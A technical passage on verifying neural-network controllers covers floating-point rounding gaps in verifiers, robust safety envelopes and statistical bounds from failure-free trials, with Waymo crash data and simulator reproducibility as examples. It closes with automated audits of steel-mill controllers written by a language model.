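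*Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, by automatically assembling perception networks and running each one in both the training software and the vehicle's software. It found 16 crashes in Apollo and 9 in Autoware. It also found 21 bugs in Apollo and 16 in Autoware in which the outputs disagreed or were "not a number", the code for an undefined result. The causes of the Apollo disagreements included mismatched implementations and precision errors. These networks were built to expose bugs, so the counts do not measure how often a production car would encounter one. They do show that freezing the weights is not enough to keep safety evidence valid, because the evidence also depends on one compiled program on one type of chip, and a rebuild can change that program.

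### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output of the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, while a practically sound verifier correctly bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

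Their proof needs only a sum, which every network contains. Suppose a processor keeps two significant decimal digits and has to add 4, 4, 4, 100 and -100. The true answer is 12. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the interval always contains the true answer. Adding from left to right, it gets exactly 12 after the three 4s, [110, 120] after adding 100, and [10, 20] after adding -100.

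The program might start with 100 instead. Then 100 + 4 = 104 rounds to 100, as do the next two sums, and the final result is 0. The verifier's interval contains the true answer but not the program's result. If the verifier follows the program's order, it gets [0, 30], which contains both.

In general, interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding rule. If the program may add in any order, an interval computed from one order can miss a possible output, even if that order starts with the largest number. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help either, because the deployed program still rounds. For a plain sum, the more elaborate bounds in α,β-CROWN and similar tools reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it, so they have the same weakness.

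Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment environment, and each of the eight verifiers they tested wrongly approved some of them. This shows that the verifiers are not practically sound, but not how often they are wrong about networks that were not designed to cause such errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that contradicted the guarantees of two verifiers. A real-number verifier can also report a counterexample that is not one for the deployed program.

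### Verifying the code itself

An obvious remedy is to verify the program instead of the mathematical network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested this on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. One concerns SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). Over real numbers, it never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic,

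SoftSign(15) = 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) = 0.93749994

The true value rises by about a hundred-millionth between these points. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the program rounds the denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381, and the quotient falls. If a function never decreases, its lowest value on an interval is at the left end. A verifier that relies on this rule would miss the program's lower output.

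Software verifiers can reason about the deployed arithmetic, but they cannot yet reliably verify whole networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight tools, which on average gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the examples, a wrong verdict on 3 per cent, and no verdict on the rest. They conclude that the tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time. The practical alternative is to bound the difference between the outputs of the program and the real-number network, then prove that the closed loop tolerates a difference of that size.

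### How much error the car can absorb

Suppose the car's program commands an action that differs from -θx by at most δ. Write a for the closed-loop factor 1.2 - θ, and e for the error, which can change at every step. Then x' = ax + e, and if a is between 0 and 1, the state after t steps satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ a^t |x(0)| + δ(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t-1))

The first term decays to zero, and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 - a), so the car settles within δ/(1 - a) of the middle. With θ = 0.25, a is 0.95 and the limit is 20δ. With θ = 0.201, a is 0.999 and the limit is 1,000δ. Both controllers are stable over real numbers, but the second has a limit fifty times as large.

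Small processors often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with an implied binary point. If a number keeps b binary digits after the point, cutting off the rest introduces an error of up to 2^-b. The table is calculated as if the program's only error came from cutting off digits in the final action.

| Digits after the point | δ | Limit at factor 0.95 | Limit at factor 0.999 |
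|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 mm | 7.8 cm | 3.9 m |
| 12 | 0.24 mm | 4.9 mm | 24 cm |
| 16 | 0.015 mm | 0.3 mm | 1.5 cm |

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the car in the same direction. With 8 digits and a factor of 0.999, the proof cannot even guarantee that the car stays within 1.5 metres of the middle.

Rounding the weight can do more damage than rounding the action. With 8 binary digits after the point, a weight of 0.25 is stored exactly as 64/256, but 0.201 is rounded to 51/256, or about 0.1992. This is below the stability limit of 0.2, so each step multiplies the car's error by about 1.0008, and the error doubles about every 890 steps. The car drifts out of its lane even though the stability proof for 0.201 is correct.

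### A safe rule that fails under any error

The safety proof for a real plant has to include the margin. VerSAILLE uses a control envelope to prove safety for unlimited time. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends it to controllers with errors in sensing, computation and actuation.

The paper's introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. It chooses a speed v towards the wall and keeps it for a time T. The envelope permits any v ≥ 0 that satisfies p - Tv ≥ 0, so the robot cannot pass the wall before it chooses again. This rule is provably safe over real numbers. But when p is 0, the only permitted speed is exactly 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because the robot cannot reverse and small forward errors can still add up until it hits the wall.

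The repair is to let the robot back away and to leave room for the error:

p - T(v + δ) ≥ 0

where v may now be negative and δ is the largest error in the speed. Teuber and colleagues prove that an envelope with reverse motion is robust if δ is at most half the robot's top speed. If there is a second wall behind the robot, at a distance W from the first, then δT must also be at most W/2.

Robustness is defined here as a game. The controller picks an action from the envelope, then an opponent picks the worst error within the stated limits. The envelope is robust if the controller always has some action that keeps the system safe whatever the opponent does. A particular controller has to meet a stricter condition because it doesn't search for a good action. The action it computes must keep the system safe under every permitted error. If the envelope is not robust, no controller can pass this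 test against it, so checking the envelope first tells engineers whether the problem is in the network or the envelope.

The robot's controller is a simple formula, v = 9.5 - 100/(p + 10), with T = 1, where p is the measured distance to the wall and v is the commanded speed toward it. If the constant were 10 instead of 9.5, the command at the wall would be exactly 0, which is safe over real numbers but leaves no margin for error. With 9.5, the robot backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5. If the sensor reads 0.25 when the robot is touching the wall, the command is 9.5 - 100/10.25, or about -0.256, and an error of 0.25 in the speed still leaves it slightly negative. A theorem prover confirmed that errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor and the speed are safe at every distance from 0 to 100.

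### Generating an implementation that fits the margin

Once engineers know how much error is tolerable, they can choose the arithmetic to match. Teuber and colleagues use a tool called Daisy, which computes a guaranteed limit on the rounding error and shortens the numbers as far as the tolerable error allows. With 32 bits throughout, the robot's program has a worst-case error of 0.00000537 and takes 68 processor cycles. The proof holds for errors up to 0.25, about 47,000 times as large, so Daisy could generate a version that uses at most 17 bits per number and takes 30 cycles.

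They then applied the method to neural networks for cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. The aircraft networks are the two that the earlier VerSAILLE work proved safe over real numbers.

| Controller | Proof over real numbers | Proof with errors | Generating the code | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
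| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

The original cruise-control envelope was not robust. It allowed the car to approach until only full braking would prevent a crash, on the assumption that the brakes would then deliver exactly the full deceleration. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new one safe, and verified the network with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. The aircraft envelope needed no revision, although its robustness is limited.

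The other three networks output one action from a list, which makes rounding harder to handle. Close to the boundary between "brake" and "accelerate", an arbitrarily small error can switch one to the other. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows the same effect in classifiers, where the order of additions alone can change the predicted class, mostly near such boundaries. Since the proof cannot require that the action never changes, it has to show that both actions are safe wherever a change might occur.

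Shorter numbers brought little benefit for the networks. The first cruise-control program needed 31 or 32 bits almost everywhere to guarantee an error below 1.0, probably because the error bound adds up worst-case errors across more than 12,000 parameters. The aircraft programs needed up to 42 bits. The guarantee still depends on Daisy and the hardware compiler being correct.

Fixed-point arithmetic helps with any such proof because numbers in the same format add up to the same total in any order, unless the total overflows by exceeding the largest number the format can hold. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes training a network to keep its internal state away from values that could cause overflow. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes a more radical change, which is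 to build hardware that computes with real numbers to whatever precision is needed, so that the proof and the program use the same arithmetic.

### Charging an existing program for its rounding

Murray works in the opposite direction. He takes an existing classifier and calculates how much of its margin rounding could use up. The ordinary check for a real-number network is

m > Lε

where m is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and a competitor, ε is the largest change in the input, and L limits how fast the gap can change. No such L exists for the deployed program, because its output changes in small jumps, and two almost identical inputs can fall on either side of a jump. Murray keeps the L of the real-number network and subtracts a separate allowance:

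m - Lε - E > 0

Here m is the gap that the program computes, and E covers the rounding error at the original input and at every input within ε of it. The bound holds for any order of additions within each layer, which avoids the problem that Szász and colleagues identified.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance had little effect on the share of inputs certified for five of the six classifiers Murray tested. The share fell from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent for handwritten digits and from 82.9 to 76.8 per cent for a particle-physics task, but from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Comparing the program with a 64-bit run of the same network tightened the allowance and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0 per cent. The allowance did not reduce the share in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs.

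These certificates cover single classifications and do not model a plant, so they are weaker than a closed-loop proof. But a bound of this kind could supply the δ that such a proof needs. It would not yet cover many vehicle programs, because the theory excludes activation functions that themselves round, such as tanh. It also excludes merged operations and specialised accelerators, which compilers such as TensorRT use to save time.

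### Whether sensor noise makes rounding irrelevant

Many engineers would object that these errors are far too small to matter. Suppose the car's camera misjudges its position by up to 5 cm. With θ = 0.25, the action is wrong by up to 1.25 cm. Rounding an action of less than half a metre to 32 bits changes it by at most 15 nanometres, about 800,000 times less, so a controller that tolerates the camera's error will hardly be affected by the rounding.

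The evidence supports this for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray searched for certified test images that rounding would make the program misclassify. He found none at the usual values of ε for the three normally trained networks in this experiment. The smallest changes at which he could construct any failure were around a ten-millionth.

But the objection assumes that the safety proof already leaves slightly more margin than sensor noise requires. Teuber and colleagues note that many proofs of control envelopes assume perfect sensors and actuators for simplicity. The rule for the robot at the wall has no margin for sensor or arithmetic error, so even an arithmetic error much smaller than the sensor noise can make it unsafe.

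The comparison also changes with the number format. With 8 digits after the binary point, the error in the action is up to 3.9 mm, almost a third of the camera's contribution. Rounding error may also be more persistent than noise. Random, independent errors of typical size s partly cancel, so at a factor of 0.999 the car typically strays about 22 times s from the middle, while a constant error of size s moves it 1,000 times s. Cutting off digits always errs in the same direction, so it can move the car as far as random noise about 45 times larger.

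Rounding errors can exceed the result itself if a network's internal values are very large and nearly cancel. Murray altered the weights of three networks to produce this effect. The networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but up to 7.9 per cent of the certificates for ordinary test images were false. Manino and colleagues recall that a faulty conversion between number types once destroyed a rocket worth 370 million dollars.

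An allowance for noise also does not cover the other differences between the file and the program. An undefined output, a wrong padding convention or a missing operation can change the action by any amount. To find such faults, engineers have to run the compiled program on the type of processor the vehicle uses and compare its outputs with those of the verified network.

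## How much testing can show

No proof yet covers a whole car, including its cameras, its compiled software and the weather it drives in, but engineers can run the complete system many times and count how often it fails. These tests include whatever the plant model left out. They cover only some of the possible runs, however, so their value depends on how much engineers can infer from those runs about the rest.

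### Trials without a failure

Let p be the probability that one trial ends in failure, for example that the car leaves its lane. If every trial has the same p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 - p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The 95 per cent bound is therefore the solution of

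(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 - p) = -3.0. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so the bound on p is about 3/n.

| Trials, all clean | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Three hundred clean trials therefore support, at most, the claim that the controller fails in under 1 per cent of trials. A controller that fails in exactly 1 per cent would pass all 300 about one time in 20. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95 per cent confidence, and engineers need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

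When the verifier proves every sampled start safe, the same bound gives a stronger guarantee than the formula used for controllers that steer by camera, because that formula has to hold whatever fraction of starting states is safe. With 1,000 sampled starts, the bound guarantees that at least 99.7 per cent of starting states are safe, instead of 95.7 per cent. Guaranteeing at most one unsafe start in a million takes 3 million proofs instead of 1.8 trillion.

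### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the paper appeared, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would mean driving until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that driverless cars were safe.

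That project is now Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five parts of the United States. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is nearly the RAND figure, but it does not complete RAND's test, which allows no deaths in those miles. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant. Its results for more common outcomes are below.

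| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | -95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | -82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | -82% |

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. The match is only by area, although Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as following "identical routes". The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so the figures show an improvement on present traffic, which is an easier standard than a sober driver in a new car. An insurance study over 25 million miles made a stricter comparison, with cars from model years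 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its cars had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for bodily injury than these cars.

The overall result has other weaknesses, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The published differences imply about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A 95 per cent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is only about 15 per cent of the benchmark. Results for single cities are much weaker. Waymo's table shows a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta because none had occurred there. Waymo estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the 5.4 million miles the fleet had covered in the city. A driver who only matched the benchmark would have a 30 per cent chance, e^(-1.2), of having none over that distance.

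At such low counts, a few missing cases matter. Waymo needs a police report to count a crash as serious, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. The injury comparison also depends on an estimate that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction to the human rate, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Outside researchers have also found a reduction. An analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that driverless Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years (cited in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). Jang's own study uses federal crash reports from every operator, but it compares kinds of crash rather than crash rates because few operators publish their mileage.

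Jang also shows how these reports can mislead. Towing is a poor measure of severity, since operators tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself. Injury rates can mislead too, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty and had no occupants to injure. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes Jang compared and in 66 per cent of the human ones, but excluding empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent. Waymo replies that airbag deployments do not depend on passengers, and they fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes.

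### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes that the weights stay fixed, that the trials are independent and that the test conditions match those in use.

Updating a controller during testing restarts the count of clean trials. If the first 290 of 300 clean trials used one version and the last 10 used a new one, only those 10 count for the new version, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few. The results therefore describe the whole service over time, including the staff who advise cars remotely, and do not establish the safety of the latest release.

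Trials are not independent when they share a cause of failure. If low sun blinds the camera in every run on some days and in none on others, then 300 runs spread over 10 days count as only 10 independent trials of that problem. Completing them all without a failure shows only that fewer than 26 per cent of days are bad. In a simulator that repeats itself exactly, 300 runs from the same starting state count as one trial.

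When test conditions differ from those in use, engineers can miss a failure that they would easily find in other conditions. Suppose a controller fails on 20 per cent of trips on ice and on no others. If ice makes up 1 per cent of test trips, the failure rate in testing is 0.2 per cent, and the controller has a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If ice makes up 10 per cent of trips in use, the real failure rate is 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent bound inferred from those 300 trials. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

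### The best of 20 checkpoints

Training produces many checkpoints, and neighbouring ones can behave quite differently, so teams often test several and keep the one with the best score. That score is biased upwards. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each test score equals the true value plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation s. The probability that all 20 errors lie below z standard deviations is

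Φ(z)^20

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. This reaches one half at z = 1.82, and the largest of the 20 errors averages 1.87. The best checkpoint therefore looks about 1.9s better than it is.

For example, if every checkpoint succeeds in 90 per cent of trials and each is tested 100 times, the standard error s is 3 percentage points. The best-scoring checkpoint typically scores about 95 per cent, so it appears to fail half as often as it does. The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, to 2.5s for 100 and 3.2s for 1,000.

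If the checkpoints really differ, choosing the one with the highest score tends to pick a better controller. The chosen checkpoint's score is still too high, by about 1.3s when the true differences are as large as the noise. The remedy is to freeze that checkpoint and test it on new trials. Only those trials count towards n in the 3/n bound.

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, note that papers on reinforcement learning typically report the peak average return from the last tenth of training, measured on 5 to 10 random scenarios. They applied a stricter test to 25 publicly available controllers for four simulated robots, failing any controller that reached an unsafe state in even one sampled run. Nineteen failed, but this does not show that all 19 have high failure rates.

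Passing a test is also weaker evidence when a team tests several controllers and keeps one that passes. A controller that fails in 1 per cent of trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. If a team tries ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

If a controller fails once in 50,000 trips, nearly all random tests will be uneventful. A search for failures instead adjusts the other traffic, the weather or the starting state until something goes wrong. *CrashDojo* (2026) compares four search methods on 300 driving scenes. The methods made the tested car collide in 101, 106, 163 and 177 scenes, or 34 to 59 per cent. The collision rate therefore depends on the search method as much as on the car, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

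A collision found this way gives engineers a failure to fix, but it does not show how often the same circumstances arise. If the search finds no collisions, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the search did not draw its trials at random from normal use.

Importance sampling uses dangerous trials to estimate a rate. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality, and the calculation corrects for this by multiplying each result by

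weight = probability in real use / probability in the test

Suppose that one trip in 10,000 meets a lorry stopped just round a bend, and that the controller hits it in 20 per cent of those trips. The true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. A thousand ordinary trips would produce 0.02 crashes on average. Now let the simulator put the lorry into half of the trips, so each trip with a lorry has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Of 1,000 trips, about 500 include the lorry and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is

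100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

which is 1 in 50,000, with a standard error of just under 10 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million trips for the same precision.

The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of stopped lorries. If they are five times as common as the engineers think, the crashes are also five times as common as estimated. The method can also miss failures that nobody thought to make more common. Suppose the controller also crashes in one ordinary trip in 10,000 because of glare. Only 500 of the simulated trips are ordinary, so the test has a 5 per cent chance of including such a crash. The engineers will most likely estimate 1 crash in 50,000 trips, when the true rate is 6 in 50,000.

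### Training and statistical verification together

Statistical model checking automates this kind of test. A program draws random scenarios, runs the controller in each, and stops when it has enough evidence to bound the failure rate. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo combine this method with training. They start with a region of states around the target where a simple linear controller is provably stable, given a linear model of the plant. The program then repeats four steps.

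1. Train a neural network with an evolution strategy on a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and disturbances.
2. Draw new scenarios from the whole region, and check that no run breaks a safety limit or earns much less reward than promised.
3. If any run fails, add its scenario to the training set and train again.
4. If none fails, enlarge the region along one axis and start again.

If the program cannot find a controller that passes in a larger region, it returns to the last controller that passed and tries another axis. *SMC-ES* introduced this method of training and verification, and *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) later reused it.

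Curcio, Cao and Caccamo set both the tolerated failure rate and the chance of wrongly approving a controller at 1 per cent. The formula for trials without failure then requires 459 runs. They do not report how many runs they used, but *SMC-ES* gives a figure of well over 1,000 consecutive runs for the same settings. The extra runs are useful because the program verifies many candidates, and each attempt gives a bad controller another chance to pass. A controller that fails in 1 per cent of runs would pass 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts.

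The study covers a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. The table gives the percentage of simulated scenarios in which each controller broke a safety limit. The comparison controllers all use soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Controller | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
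| New method, with or without noise in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.7 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| SAC, reward for stability | 2.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
| SAC, penalty for violations | 2.6 | 7.1 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| SAC, correcting the linear controller | 5.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 40.7 |

The zeros mean that no sampled run failed, while the certificate allows a failure rate of up to 1 per cent.

The enlarged region is 6.14 times the size of the initial one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. The figures differ because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. If the figures are ratios of volume, both regions grew by an average of 57 per cent per dimension, since 6.14^(1/4) and 224^(1/12) are both about 1.57. The linear controller is guaranteed to be stable from every state in the initial region if the model's assumptions hold, but in the enlarged region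 the network may fail from one start in a hundred.

Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller with two verified networks on hardware. One network had been trained with noise in its observations and actions. When the physical cart-pole started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 metres from its target, this network settled it within 58 to 85 control steps, or less than two seconds, and within 62 to 86 steps when a powerful fan disturbed it. The linear controller took at least 953 steps without the fan. In an indoor flight cage with the fan on, both networks flew the quadrotor through a series of waypoints, but the linear controller failed.

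These results show that the networks can work on physical machines. They do not establish a failure rate, because Curcio and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated the hardware runs. Before the real flights, each controller made three consecutive runs in a second simulator, but three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

The controllers from the first round of training had passed statistical verification in the initial region, yet neither of the two quadrotor controllers completed the course in the second simulator. The cart-pole controller trained without noise also failed to stabilise the pole. The quadrotors may have left the small region for which the program had verified them, or the second simulator's physics may have differed too much from the first. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but a certificate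 from one simulator was not enough to predict success in another.

### Simulators as evidence

In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between seven simulators and reality with a simple collision. A steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. They ran the physical experiment 16 times and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. Each simulator ran 16 parallel copies from identical starting conditions, with fixed random seeds. A program then paired the simulated cubes with the real ones to minimise the average distance within pairs. The table gives this distance in centimetres, along with the same measure between parallel copies and between repeated runs.

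| Simulator | Gap to reality | Between copies | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 3.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| MJX | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Genesis | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 5.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Madrona | 211.6 | 32.5 | 11.5 |

Six of the seven simulators missed by one to three cube widths. In the seventh, Madrona, friction was too weak and the cubes slid far away. Five of the seven gave different results when run again with identical inputs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to additions being done in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences that contact then amplifies.

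The ranking calls for some caution. ManiSkill has the smallest gap to reality, but its copies end up 4.8 centimetres apart, which may improve its score. Sixteen real collisions end differently, so a simulator that produces 16 identical results cannot match their spread, however accurate its physics. The benchmark also tests only one collision on one type of processor.

Soft objects can diverge much further. In an extreme case from *PhysLDM* (Zhang, Xu and Pan, 2026), five runs of one scene from byte-identical inputs left corresponding points as much as 442 millimetres apart. Zhang, Xu and Pan also ran 300 other scenes twice each. The final positions differed by more than 1 per cent of the object's size in 23.7 per cent of those scenes, and by more than 5 per cent in 7.7 per cent. In one example, a soft key dropped on the ground fell over in different directions in the two runs.

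Neither experiment includes a controller. Feedback can shrink such differences, as it does for the lane-keeping car with θ = 0.7. When a robot grips or walks, feedback may not shrink them enough, and one successful run shows only that success is possible. Engineers should repeat such scenarios many times and save every state of a failed run, since running it again may not reproduce the failure. Tests also need realistic variation in wind, wear or friction, which rounding noise does not replace.

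Even a very large number of simulated runs adds little by itself to a statistical claim about the real plant. If a real run fails, then either the simulation of the same scenario fails too or the two disagree, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + disagreement rate

Suppose a million simulated runs pass, and 60 real runs in randomly chosen scenarios all end as the simulator predicted. Engineers then know only that the simulator predicts the wrong outcome in less than about 5 per cent of scenarios. Without any simulation, the 60 successful real runs would have put the same bound on the controller's failure rate. To claim more, engineers need a reason to trust the simulator where they have not checked it, such as measurements of tyre friction across the whole operating domain. Simulation is much more useful for finding failures and comparing versions of a controller.

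### From simulation to supervised use

Each kind of test has gaps, so it makes sense to expose people and property to a new controller gradually. Before each step, the evidence should be strong enough to justify the risk of harm from that step.

| Step | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Simulation to closed course | Clean random trials of the frozen weights and compiled program across the operating domain; a repair or an operating restriction for every failure found by search; similar results in a second simulator |
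| Closed course to supervised use | Real runs that match the simulator's predictions; success in deliberately staged hazards; tests showing that a supervisor can take over in time |
| Supervised to unsupervised use | A review of every takeover; a bound on the accident rate that is low enough for the planned number of miles |

The quadrotor study similarly tested its controllers in the training simulator, then in the drone manufacturer's simulator, and then in the flight cage. Testing in the second simulator exposed the weakness of the first-round controllers without risking a physical drone. On a closed course, engineers can stage a rare hazard, such as the stopped lorry, as often as they like, but these tests don't show how often the hazard occurs on public roads.

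Supervised driving provides evidence of a controller's safety, but the supervisor prevents many of the failures that engineers want to count. A record without accidents therefore measures the controller and supervisor together. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each incident afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed without the supervisor. This judgement relies on a model of what would have happened, so it is safer to count doubtful cases as failures.

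Developers can also use the 3/n bound to limit how many miles they allow next. After n miles without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n, so the next m miles should bring fewer than 3m/n failures on average. For example, after a million supervised miles with no injuries and no takeovers that prevented an injury, the first 100,000 unsupervised miles should cause fewer than 0.3 injuries on average, if the controller and conditions stay the same. But the same million miles bound the death rate only at 300 per 100 million miles, far above the human rate. Removing the supervisor therefore also requires other evidence, such as tests with staged hazards and proofs, in addition to any approval tests that the law requires.

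Waymo defends early release by citing a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which the earlier steps are meant to test.

Waymo judges each release candidate against acceptance criteria before release, rather than approving it based on the fleet's record. It then uses crash data to check whether that process works. New weights should go into a small part of the fleet first, because they have no incident-free miles of their own yet.

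## Checking controllers produced by another AI model

Supervised trials and gradual release suit a controller that changes a few times a year, but a language model can write controllers much faster. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports searches in which a language model wrote up to 30 candidates in about 40 minutes. Engineers can't test every candidate over a million miles of driving, so they first need quick checks that remove most of the bad ones. Which checks they use depends on whether the model produced code, settings for a conventional controller or network weights.

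### Code for a steel mill

In hot rolling, a heated steel slab passes between rollers several times until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Siboni and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write such controllers as short Python functions. In each round, the model proposed three strategies, chose one, wrote the code and received detailed results from eight simulated jobs. The best program from 52 searches averaged 60.9 points on 81 further jobs, compared with 46.7 for a simple hand-written program. But it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written one.

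A metallurgist can read such a program and question each rule, such as a branch in the best program that can never run. But a search produces too many candidates to read closely, so Siboni and colleagues built an automated audit. It scans the code for faults such as forbidden imports and unguarded divisions, calculates the range of each output, and checks eleven formal requirements. Three concern safety: the controller must never roll the slab thinner than its target, exceed the mill's reduction limit for one pass, or command a negative reduction. Three concern the direction in which outputs change, such as requiring a larger reduction for a thicker slab. Three require each output to respond to the relevant measurements, and two require repeatable outputs without sudden jumps.

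The audit proves requirements where it can with Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Suppose a generated program for the lane-keeping car sets u = 0 if the car is within 0.1 metres of the middle and u = -0.7x otherwise. The audit would translate both branches into formulas and use Z3 to search for an x between -1.5 and 1.5 whose next value lies outside that range. The first branch leaves the car at most 0.12 metres from the middle and the second at most 0.75, so no such x exists and the program is safe from every permitted start. To check a direction requirement, the audit translates the program twice, gives one copy a higher rolling force, for example, and uses Z3 to check whether that copy can output a higher speed.

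When Z3 cannot decide a requirement, the audit tests it on 207 inputs. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The table gives results for 174 programs.

| Requirement | Proved | Disproved | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three safety requirements | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains in the steel, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
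| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

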